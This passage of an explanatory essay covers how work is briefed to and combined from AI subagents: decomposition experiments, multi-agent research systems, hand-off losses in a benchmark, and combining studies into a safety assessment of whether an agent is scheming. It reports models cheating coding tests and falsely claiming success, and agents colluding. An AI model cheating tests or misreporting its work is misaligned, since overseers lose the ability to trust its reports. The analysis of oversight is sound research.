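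These results don't show that factored cognition is impossible. Ought expected larger arguments to do better, and amplification needs only a small gain at each step. But its experiments with people only got as far as arguments with a few steps, far smaller than the trees in the proposal.

### Iterated decomposition

Ought later applied the same approach to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used it to answer questions about scientific papers for Elicit, Ought's research assistant. Their main model could handle 4,096 tokens, including its answer, so they had to split up long papers. The existing method picked the paragraph that looked most relevant and had the model answer from that.

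Iterated decomposition is a way of improving such a method by hand. A developer runs the method on papers with known answers and looks through the record of every step to find the one that failed. The developer then changes that step, perhaps by splitting it further, supplying more context or rewording the prompt, and runs the method again.

Splitting up a paper worked best when one paragraph was enough to answer the question. To find out whether a clinical trial had used a placebo, the researchers asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers, which raised accuracy from 71 to 98 percent. A simple keyword search got 94 percent. Describing the placebo was harder because the details were often spread through the paper. Accuracy on that task rose from 25 to 65 percent, but the test covered only 20 trials.

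Another task was to report how well patients had kept to their treatment. The original method made 64 errors, and in 51 of them the model said that the paper didn't mention adherence when it did. In all 51, the model had received a paragraph without the answer. Even with the right paragraphs, it was correct only 77 percent of the time. Often it misjudged how much detail the researchers wanted, reporting that patients' compliance was good but leaving out the figures.

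Worked examples conveyed much of that unstated standard without the experts having to explain it. Each example had a question, a passage and an expert's answer. With the improved selection of paragraphs, adding examples raised accuracy from 61 to 70 percent.

Adding context to each paragraph was less successful. A model inserted notes in square brackets, taken from earlier paragraphs, so that each paragraph would make sense alone. Reppert and colleagues report that this helped identify a paper's experiments and the groups of patients in each, but they compare it with the original method, which also selected paragraphs less well. Compared with the improved selection alone, the notes raised accuracy on experiments from 55 to 65 percent but lowered it on patient groups from 78 to 75 percent and on adherence from 61 to 54 percent. The researchers think that the adherence paragraphs were mostly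 clear already and that the notes only added noise.

The developers also did much of the hardest part, which was seeing what each step lacked and supplying it. They could do this because they had read papers like the ones in the test and had the correct answers. Someone delegating a new research question has no correct answers to help her find which step lacked context.

Longer context windows have removed the original reason for cutting up a paper. A window of a million tokens is more than 200 times the size of the one Reppert and colleagues had, and easily fits a whole paper along with its code and the delegator's notes. A model that reads everything doesn't depend on being given the right paragraph, though it may still overlook that paragraph because of context rot. When Reppert and colleagues filled the prompt with as much of each paper as would fit, the model described only 30 percent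 of the placebos correctly. This result is poor evidence about current systems, because the model was much weaker and the papers may have been cut short.

A larger context window doesn't supply a standard that nobody has written down, so the worked examples are as useful as before. People still split research among AI subagents with partial briefs, and the subagents have the second person's problem whenever the parts depend on each other. People also can't check any more of the work than before. Reppert and colleagues objected to the filled prompt partly because answers were hard to check when nobody could tell which part of the paper they came from. A delegator who has to approve an answer without reading everything behind it still has that reason to ask for the work in steps.

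## A lead agent briefing its subagents

Ought's developers wrote the instructions for each step by hand. In many newer systems, a lead agent writes them for its subagents. The lead agent both receives the task and delegates parts of it, so knowledge about the task can be lost between the user and the lead agent, and again between the lead agent and the subagents.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's Research feature. When a user submits a query, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its context window, which the system truncates beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then starts three to five subagents at a time and assigns each an aspect of the query. The subagents search, judge what they find and report back. The lead agent combines their reports and decides whether to start more subagents. When it has enough information,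 another agent matches the claims in the final report to their sources.

One test query was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. This task is easy to split among subagents, because each can look up one company's directors without knowing anything about another's. A single agent, searching one step at a time, failed to find the answer.

### Three searches for one chip shortage

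At first, Anthropic's engineers let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The instruction fit either period and didn't include what the other subagents were doing. The lead agent had the user's query and its own plan, so it could have specified the period and each subagent's share of the work.

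The engineers then taught the lead agent to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries for its task. In the deception probe example, the objective might be to measure how well the frozen probe works on the two fine-tuned models the company serves. The output could be a table showing AUC and cases caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The lead agent could direct the subagent to the team's test set and evaluation script, and the boundaries would rule out retraining the probe.

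A brief like that removes most of the ambiguity in "still works". However, none of the four items covers what the result is for, and a lead agent could fill in all four without mentioning the 400 reserved transcripts, unless it happened to treat them as a boundary.

The engineers also had to tell the lead agent how much work to put into each question. Early versions started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries. The engineers added numbers to the lead agent's prompt: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

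Another standard became apparent only in testing, when people noticed that the agents kept choosing content farms (sites written to rank well in searches) over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. The engineers presumably already knew that content farms are poor sources, but they added guidance on source quality only after seeing these results. The guidance helped.

### The gain and the token bill

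In June 2025, Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on an internal research test. Anthropic didn't give the underlying scores, but if the gain is relative and the test was scored out of 100, the single agent can't have scored above 53. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams used about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent.

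Much of the gain may come from the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variance in performance. Anthropic says that such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2 percent gain is therefore weak evidence of how good the briefs were.

A study by Google researchers, reported in Fortune (2025), comes a little closer to isolating the lead agent's contribution. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinating agent did 80 percent better than a single agent, while agents working in parallel on narrow roles without a coordinator did 57 percent better than a single agent. The coordinator evidently helped, but it could have done so through better briefings or by combining the results better.

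Anthropic has since become more cautious. Its later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, reports that these systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. According to the guide, some teams spent months building elaborate systems, then found that a better prompt for one agent did as well. In one experiment with separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing software, the subagents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

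The guide advises giving tasks that require the same knowledge to the same agent. An agent that builds a feature should also test it, because it already knows why it made each choice. Different agents can research market trends in Asia and in Europe. Yet Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends separate subagents for designing, implementing and testing, so that each can concentrate without noise from the other stages. It also asks for clear handoffs between them, and whether the split works probably depends on those handoffs. If the design document contains everything the next agent needs, splitting the stages does little harm.

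### A bird that doesn't match its background

Walden Yan of Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice the day before Anthropic's account came out. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagines an agent building a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. The agent gives one subagent the moving background and another the bird. The first builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game and moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine the two.

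Yan thinks copying the user's request into both briefs isn't enough, because a real request usually comes out of a longer conversation, and the lead agent may have used several tools before deciding how to split the work. Any detail from that conversation or tool use could change how a subagent should interpret its part. He concludes that subagents need the full record of what the other agents have seen and done, not just a message.

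Giving both subagents the full record doesn't fully solve the problem. They know they are working on Flappy Bird, but they may still draw in different visual styles because each makes small decisions as it works and can't see the other's. No brief could have included these decisions in advance, just as none could when the probe question was split among three people. Conflicts between parallel subagents also include duplicated code and different choices of API (the interface through which one program calls another), according to jxnl.co's (2025) write-up of a session with Yan.

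Yan therefore recommends a single agent that does the parts in order, so that its context includes every earlier decision. For jobs too long for one context window, he suggests a separate model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. He calls this hard to get right, and Cognition trained a small model for it. This compression is a form of compaction, so it can lose rules in the same way.

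The game is an invented example and the post includes no measurements, but Yan gives one case from practice. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file from that description. The small model often got the edit wrong because of slight ambiguities in the description, and by 2025 a single model usually did both steps.

The two companies disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic also says that teams of agents suit tasks poorly when all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that most coding has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. Its subagents mainly read, so if two of them search for the same thing, they waste money but don't break each other's work. But reading also involves implicit decisions. The subagents that picked 2021 and 2025 for the chip shortage made conflicting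 ones, as the two game builders did.

### Cognition's second thoughts

Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition had found some multi-agent setups that work. In most of them, only one agent writes code and the others advise it. He still thinks agents that write in parallel make conflicting choices.

In one of these arrangements, a reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent whose code it checks. On average it catches two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe. Yan suggests that the reviewer benefits from a short context, without the text that the coding agent has built up over hours of work. It also has to work out what the code does from the code alone, so it can question a mistake that came from the user's own instructions. The coding agent then uses its fuller knowledge to dismiss comments that go against the user's wishes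 or fall outside the task.

Cognition does the reverse when a cheaper model asks a stronger one for advice. It gives the stronger model a copy of the entire context, because that model may miss something important if it receives only part of it. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" also work better than specific ones, because the cheaper model is less able to judge which part of the problem matters. When the stronger model needs a file that the cheaper one never opened, it should tell the cheaper model to read the file and come back, but by default it often makes up a theory instead.

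Devin can also act as a manager for other copies of Devin, and here the delegation problems are familiar. Managers give overly detailed orders about code they don't know well. They assume that the agents under them know what they know. A subagent that discovers something its siblings need doesn't pass it on by default. Yan attributes this last failure to training, since models haven't practised in settings where they had to share discoveries. (These are a company's observations about its own product, without published comparisons, though a company has little reason to exaggerate its product's faults.)

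### An exact name lost in a paraphrase

Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured one kind of loss directly in *AppSci-Bench*, a benchmark in which a model must build a working AI agent for a business, such as one that checks documents for breaches of company policy. In their own scaffold, a lead agent interviews a simulated business user and hands the coding to a subagent. The subagent receives only two pieces of free text, a task and some context, and starts a new conversation with each call, though files in the shared workspace persist.

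In three of the seven tasks, the finished program receives documents as attachments, with each document's contents in a field called `file_data`. The lead agent's standing instructions include this name. They also tell the lead agent to write clear, specific task descriptions with relevant context, and say that the subagent handles implementation details. These instructions are sensible, but they don't tell the lead agent to copy the field name exactly.

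In one build of the policy checker, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, but not `file_data`, so the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review. It scored 0.37, while another build whose brief included an instruction to decode the "file data" scored 0.50.

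The researchers searched 292 builds by seven models for hand-off losses. They counted a failure as a hand-off loss if the lead agent had the field name but did not include it in any brief to the subagent. This happened in 29 of the 126 builds on tasks with attachments (23 percent) and in none of the 166 builds on the other four tasks.

The zero is less informative than it looks, because programs without attachments can't lose the name of an attachment field. On one of those four tasks, checking invoices, Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether the program returned the fields the business user required. They checked neither on the other three. So the comparison doesn't show that briefs for those tasks were more complete.

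Across the three attachment tasks, lead agents failed to pass on the name `file_data` in 24 of 42 builds of the policy checker, four of 42 for a task on making slides, and one of 42 for a task on customer calls. The customer-call description told the reader to decode `file_data` to get the transcript, whereas the policy description had no section on the interface. The lead agents knew the name in both cases, but they passed it on much more reliably when the task description included it.

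The result also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each kept the name in all 18 of their attachment builds. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four, and the weakest model, GPT-OSS-120B, lost it in eight. Policy checkers built without the name averaged 0.18 and the rest averaged 0.44, but part of that gap must come from weaker models losing the name more often.

Twenty-five builds failed on the required response fields. In 19 of them, the lead agent never got the field names from the business user, and in the other six, the subagent had the names but still made a mistake. None failed because of the handover from lead agent to subagent, perhaps because a lead agent is more likely to treat a name as important when it has just had to ask for it.

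### Why the lead agent left it out

A lead agent writing a brief, like a model compacting a conversation, keeps what seems important at the time. In a brief for a policy checker, it writes a lot about policies, and a field name seems like an implementation detail. Telling the lead agent that the subagent would handle such details may even have encouraged it to leave the name out. The lead agent would have had to anticipate the subagent's code to know that the name was essential.

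Most of a brief can be reworded without causing problems. If the user asks for "serious breaches" and the lead agent writes "major violations", the subagent will do roughly the right thing. But it can't work out the exact name `file_data` from "the document text". Research tasks contain many details like this, such as the version of a dataset, the cut-off for a failure or the exact set of examples to exclude. If the lead agent in the probe example writes "score the probe on the labelled transcripts", it may mean the ordinary test set, but the subagent could easily open the 400 transcripts reserved for the audit.

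The delegator can also easily blame the wrong agent for the loss. She gave the lead agent the name, but the lead agent left it out when briefing the subagent. If she checks only her own instructions, she will find the name there and may conclude that the subagent ignored it.

A single agent avoids the loss because it doesn't have to retell anything. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in their makers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. In these tools, the agent that wrote the code had itself read `context.json`, which specified the interface, so it could copy the name from the original text and reopen the file if needed. In 54 builds on the attachment tasks, it never failed to read an attachment.

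A single agent doesn't always do better. When the agents were also told to test and improve their programs, Opus 5 scored 59.1 percent on the benchmark's main measure in Claude Code and 44.7 percent in the split scaffold. Without those instructions, it did slightly better in the split scaffold, with 55.7 percent against 51.7. The set-ups also differed in their tools and, in most cases, in how many tokens they used. Opus 5 never lost the field name, so that loss can't explain its lower score in the first comparison. The researchers suspect that other context went missing, such as the business user's answers, but this is much harder to measure than whether a name appears in the code.

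### Exact terms and source files

The least demanding remedy is to have the lead agent copy exact terms into its briefs, which adds a few dozen tokens and takes hardly any of the subagent's attention. An instruction could list the kinds of detail to copy word for word, such as file and field names, numerical limits and prohibitions. Such an instruction would probably have prevented most of the 29 losses.

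Copying matters even for rules that the delegator has already saved in a file. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code's built-in subagents for exploring files and planning don't load the project's main instruction file, to save time and money. If the researcher put her rule about the 400 transcripts in that file, it would survive compaction but wouldn't reach a subagent exploring her folders. Anthropic advises restating any rule that a subagent must have. However, a list of things to copy covers only the kinds of detail its author thought of.

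Alternatively, the lead agent can give the subagent the source file, which is how Srivastava and colleagues plan to repair their scaffold. A file's location takes up almost no space in a brief, but every subagent that opens the file has to read all of it. Five subagents reading a 10,000-token specification use 50,000 tokens between them, and each has to find the relevant line. But the lead agent doesn't have to guess which line that is. In Anthropic's Research system, subagents can also use files to return their results, sending the lead agent only a reference so that the results aren't garbled in retelling.

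If the user mentioned something only in conversation, such as Friday's decision, the only complete source is the conversation itself.

### The whole conversation or a short brief

Several tools now let a lead agent give a subagent the whole conversation. Claude Code calls this kind of subagent a fork. It starts with everything the lead agent has seen, plus its new task. LangChain's Deep Agents framework offers the same option, although by default its subagents receive only a task description. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar feature for the coding agent Qwen Code.

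Sending a 100,000-token history to four forked subagents costs less than processing 400,000 new tokens. All four requests begin with the same text, so the provider can process it once and reuse the result, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic says that a fork is cheaper than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same context.

Caching lowers the price of each fork, but the fork must still attend to the long history in its context window, which risks context rot. It also starts from the lead agent's assumptions, including the mistaken ones, so it would make a poor reviewer.

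Some systems keep the brief short on purpose. In *Hermes* (2026), a subagent receives only its own task, without the original problem or the lead agent's history. The lead agent receives only the subagents' reports, which leaves room in its context window for many rounds of delegation. The main agent in *SearchSwarm* (2026) also briefs subagents that start without any context from the earlier work. It delegates searches that may take many steps to find a single fact, but makes the important judgements itself and does a search itself when delegating would take more work than it saves. A short brief leaves out little that such searches need, because they involve a lot of reading and very few decisions.

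The lead agent may also have to pass on something it has worked out for itself. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested chains of agents in this position and checked each statement they handed over against the truth. All six models lost knowledge in the handover, and most of the loss occurred in the arrangement that a running summary produces. The paper also describes an earlier study, *Handoff Debt*, in which one agent took over another's unfinished coding task. Handover notes reduced the new agent's work but had a smaller effect on whether it solved the task, and that effect varied between models.

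An agent that takes over a coding task can presumably rediscover much of what the notes leave out, because the code is still there. A half-formed idea is harder to recover, and it has no exact terms to copy. A fork at least passes on the observations behind the idea, so the subagent has a chance to work it out again.

### Letting the subagent ask

The subagent that tried three field names evidently needed to ask a question, but it could only run shell commands, so it guessed. A question and a one-word answer would have used very few tokens, but the lead agent has to be available to reply. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's Research system, the lead agent waited for every subagent in a group to finish and couldn't steer them in the meantime. In Claude Code, subagents that have a messaging tool can now write to the agent that launched them, and Anthropic says the lead agent can send them corrections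 mid-task.

Agents aren't yet very good at asking for missing information. The simulated business user in AppSci-Bench gives a broad description of the job and gives specifics only when asked. Opus 5 obtained 65 percent of the requirements this way, more than any other model, while human participants obtained 83 percent. A subagent questioning its lead agent might do better or worse than an agent questioning a user, but it would have the same difficulty noticing what it hasn't been told.

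Srivastava and colleagues also gave Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the full specification at the start, so the models didn't need to ask for it. Scores rose in all four comparisons, by 6.8 to 19.8 points, though the researchers didn't test whether the differences exceed the normal variation between builds. Even so, a delegator who already has a written specification has little reason to make the recipient ask for it one question at a time.

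## Putting delegated results back together

When delegated results come in, the delegator becomes the recipient. Each person or agent who did a part knows things that aren't in the report, such as how they counted and which cases they left out. The delegator then joins the reports into one conclusion, and this recombination can go wrong even if every report is correct.

The stakes are highest when a developer must decide from many separate studies whether a new AI system is safe to release. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, analyses a plan to have AI agents carry out more and more of those studies.

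### From many studies to one probability

Under the plan, today's agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents together. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agents aren't scheming and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

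A developer can't test a powerful agent by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so researchers have to measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests and probes, and then judge how much these reveal about the real agent. Bowkis and colleagues call this judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria for a good answer and that people make systematic errors when judging the answers. Weighing all the results together is another such task.

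If reviewers' judgement is consistently flawed, they will miss the same kinds of error every time. Agents that learn from human approval learn from this flawed judgement, so they will tend to make mistakes that reviewers miss.

Science usually recovers from such errors by trying again. Physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error. This concern applies less to current models, whose misalignment is often easy to catch and carries less risk. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that methods tested on current models will work on much more capable ones.

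The last premise is about correct results. Suppose agents write ten papers, each with sound evidence that the new agent isn't scheming. The papers would make a strong case if they were independent, but all ten may rely on the same theory of why agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten is unreliable, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than the assessment suggests, even though no paper misstated its evidence.

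### Why AI researchers could make this worse

Human researchers face all of these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect more trouble from AI researchers:

- Training pushes agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, for example, and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
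- A solution for very capable systems may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents with the same weights, training data and training process are likely to make the same errors.

They also mention that agents can produce far more research than people can, so an assessor has more hidden connections to find and less time for each paper.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Human researchers also write to please reviewers, so agents differ from them in approval-seeking only by degree. In the shadow evaluations, experts found the flaws in the agents' papers without much trouble, and AI reviewers listed mostly the same ones. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Their evidence that agents mislead under pressure comes from impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely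 claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Of the four reasons, shared errors are the easiest to measure today, and several groups have measured them.

### Two deception rates

Recombination can go wrong before correlated errors become a concern. Suppose two agents study the same fine-tuned model, and one reports a deception rate of 5 percent while the other reports 40 percent. The delegator could average them to get 22.5 percent, or decide that one agent made a mistake.

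In fact, the first agent counted single replies, while the second counted ten-turn conversations that contained at least one deceptive reply. If each turn is independent of the others, the chance of at least one deceptive reply in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

So the two reports may agree perfectly, and 22.5 percent describes nothing at all.

She also can't safely convert one rate into the other. Deception in 5 percent of turns means deception in 5 percent of conversations if the model deceives throughout a few conversations and never in the rest, but in 50 percent if it never deceives more than once per conversation. The real figure may well be closer to 5 percent, since a model that has told one lie often has to keep it up. She would need the transcripts, or a count for each conversation, to know.

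The brief asked for a "deception rate" but never gave a unit, so neither agent lost or ignored anything. Duan's two cut-offs for a failing probe would cause the same problem if each agent used a different one.

### Caveats lost on the way up

Suppose a subagent finds no deception in 200 customer-service conversations, all in English and without tools. The lead agent reports "no deception in customer service", which becomes "the model does not deceive customers" in the final assessment. Each writer shortened the text a little, and the reader of the final assessment has no reason to ask about other languages.

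Language models tend to overgeneralise when they summarise research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared models' summaries of 100 medical articles with professional summaries of them. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high for the models, while the human summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in this respect. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

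Every further summary is another chance to lose the caveat. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) found that in 550 cases where a search gave an agent exactly one result, the agent's next message mentioned that result 57 percent of the time. If caveats survived each summary at that rate, fewer than one in five would remain after three summaries. This estimate is rough because an agent is often right to ignore a search result.

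A writer can also keep a result but drop the doubt behind it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when an agent receives only an earlier agent's decision, it can't see how fragile that decision was. The later agent may notice that a source looks weak, but it can't recover the alternatives the earlier agent nearly chose. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that produced a confident probability at the end because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

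### The same evidence twice, and a question nobody asked

Suppose one agent runs a deception probe on a set of test conversations and finds very little deception. Another agent reviews the available evidence, reads the first agent's results in a shared folder, and also concludes that the model rarely deceives. The delegator now has two favourable reports that rely on the same measurement.

The effect on her conclusion can be large. Suppose she began with a 20 percent probability that the model is deceptive, and the probe's result is five times as likely if the model is not deceptive. Counting the result once lowers her probability to about 5 percent, and counting it twice lowers it to about 1 percent. She can find the overlap in a minute if both reports list their data, but she is likely to miss it if she gets only a polished summary of "two lines of evidence."

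When a research task is divided, some questions belong to neither part. One study may test whether a model deceives people in ordinary chat, and another whether outsiders can hijack it while it uses tools. If the model passes both, there is still no test of whether it deceives people about what it did with its tools. Unlike details lost when briefing subagents, this finding never existed, even though each study fully covered its brief.

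*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes the same point about systems in general: accidents can arise from interactions between parts that all work as designed, so checking each part can't replace checking the whole. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) includes "delegation without integration" in its classification of the failures of agents working for different people.

### Five checks with one blind spot

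A developer might hope to catch remaining errors by running several checks. Suppose five checks each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all five share, and that otherwise they work as before:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.1

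The risk is now about 300 times as high. More checks of the same kind hardly help, since fifty would still miss the flaw a tenth of the time.

Suppose the developer put the chance of this flaw at 20 percent before the checks, and the checks never raise false alarms. After five clean results, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,500 if the checks are independent, but only to about 1 in 40 if they might share the blind spot, and the developer can't tell from the five reports which case applies.

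Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

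Majority voting, a common way of combining models' work, is less reliable when models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of test questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often missed it because models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

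The other option is to have one model grade another. In Goel and colleagues' study, graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model rated a smaller Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored 10 points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

These studies may overstate the problem for research. A multiple-choice question can have one tempting wrong answer that people would also choose, so some of the agreement on wrong answers comes from the questions. An open-ended study can go wrong in many more ways, so matching errors may be less likely. But there are also more places where results can share an unstated assumption, and there is no answer key to reveal it.

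### How much errors grow in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 ways in which teams of agents fail, known as MAST, grouped into flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. A reanalysis of the paper's records of 1,642 runs found at least one failure in three-quarters of them. Design flaws appeared in 58 percent of runs, misalignment in 53 percent and poor checking in 55 percent. The models are now old, and a language model applied most of the labels, but the even spread across the three groups suggests that better briefs alone wouldn't have been enough.

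Counting failures doesn't show whether errors grow as they pass between agents. One estimate, based on how the rate of misalignment rose with the number of hand-offs, is that about one brief in sixteen is misunderstood. At that rate, nearly half of all runs with ten hand-offs would include at least one misunderstanding. The estimate rests mostly on a single system, though, because the number of hand-offs hardly varied in most of the others.

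*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, covering 260 combinations of model, team and task. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a lead agent.

These numbers estimate, from the text in the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that separate agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. By the study's measure of failed tasks, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Single agents succeeded on 46.6 percent of tasks, separate agents on 37.0 percent, and teams with a lead agent on 46.3 percent. Once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect on success.

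Separate agents had a 24.1 percent rate of omitting facts that they had already established and still needed. With a lead agent, that rate was 8.3 percent, and the rate of contradictions fell from 16.8 to 9.1 percent. In the teams of separate agents, the last step only pasted the outputs together, so the difference shows what comparing them can contribute. Teams with a lead agent still did no better overall than a single agent, and on planning tasks every kind of team did much worse than a single agent.

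The timing of a check also matters. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through a chain of agents. Without any check, 60.7 percent of them survived to the end, and a check on the final output reduced this only to 58.4 percent. By then, earlier agents had rewritten the claims so much that the checker no longer had the information it needed. The chance that a false claim escaped detection rose from 24.6 percent at the start of the chain to 89.3 percent at the end.

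In He's mathematical model, each added layer of agents loses nearly half of the findings that would otherwise reach the top, but it also protects the top agent from errors made below. With two layers, the top agent reads 20 summaries instead of 400 findings, so it has far fewer chances to take in something false. A delegator should therefore prefer few layers for a complete picture, but might accept another if errors from below are the bigger worry. The model is simple and comes from a single author, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when teams of agents amplify errors and when they dampen them.

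Better models alone may not solve the problem. The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of large models reached near-total consensus and corrected almost no errors, while small models stayed more independent. One explanation it gives is that capable models write more persuasive justifications, which makes other models more likely to defer.

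### Shared definitions and stated assumptions

The simplest remedy is to agree before the work starts on what counts as deception, whether to count turns or conversations, and which version of the model to test. This would have prevented the confusion over the 5 and 40 percent figures. But researchers often find out what they should have measured only after measuring something else. Also, if a shared definition of deception leaves out lies of omission, every study that uses it will miss them, and the studies' agreement will look like strong evidence. Bowkis and colleagues similarly worry that a flaw in a metric designed by an agent would spread to all the later work that relies on it.

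A delegator can avoid some of this by standardising what teams report while letting each team choose its methods. For example, every team might have to give counts per turn and per conversation and attach its transcripts, but could decide for itself how to detect deception.

She can also require each result to come with its assumptions: the data, the model version, the theory behind the test and the conditions it didn't cover. That makes dropped caveats and double counting much easier to spot. Agents can help by asking questions at each hand-off. In an example from *AgentAsk* (2025), a request to verify the source value can catch a mistake in units before other agents build on it. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) carries uncertainty along a chain of agents as a number. In one case, the last agent followed a flawed plan and gave a wrong answer with apparent confidence, but the method still assigned the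 answer high uncertainty because of an earlier misreading.

For larger bodies of evidence, Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, which map how the probability of each claim depends on others. Someone still has to build the network, and they can include only the assumptions they notice. An assumption that everyone in a field shares is probably the easiest to overlook. Comparing studies two at a time can also miss dependencies. Suppose one report gives the result of a coin toss, another gives the result of a second toss, and a third states only whether the two matched. Any two of these reports are independent, but together they determine the remaining one. Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of papers can depend on each other in the same way.

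### Replication and one reader for everything

Independent replication guards against slips and lucky results if the second team doesn't see the first team's answer. A second copy of the same agent offers little protection against a shared blind spot. An equally accurate model from another company is somewhat better, though Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest that it will still share many errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, adds that agents may agree because they defer to each other or even collude. It recommends checks that are less likely to share the agents' errors, such as an executable test, a measurement withheld from the agents, or a person who knows the right answer.

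Those checks work well for code and many experiments, but nobody has the right answer to compare with when the question is whether an agent is scheming. Human replicators would at least bring different habits, though Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases as a source of correlated error, along with the agents themselves and methods common to a whole field.

The remaining option is to give one person or agent the whole argument. Someone who has read all the studies can notice that two of them use different units, that three rely on the same transcripts, or that nobody tested deception about tools. The other remedies wouldn't reliably reveal the untested question, because it isn't in any report. The person or agent with the whole argument should also see the full studies, or at least be able to open them, since summaries may have lost the details that conflict.

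Relying on one reader to combine all the results doesn't scale easily. A person can't read thousands of agent-written papers, and an agent that reads them all will suffer from context rot. Whoever does the reading becomes a single point of failure and may have to judge work beyond their own expertise. Having an agent select the most important papers makes the reading manageable, but the assessment then depends on that agent's judgement of what is important.

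Splitting up the safety assessment itself again raises the problem of combining the results. In debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, the systems break a claim into a deductive argument, so the claim holds if every step holds. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing method of this kind combines such probabilities well.

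They also suggest research on having an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people can check properly. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the condensed studies alone. That would leave fewer pieces to combine and less correlation between them to account for. But the score rewards agreement with the original conclusions, so if the original papers all missed something, the condensed studies would probably miss it too.

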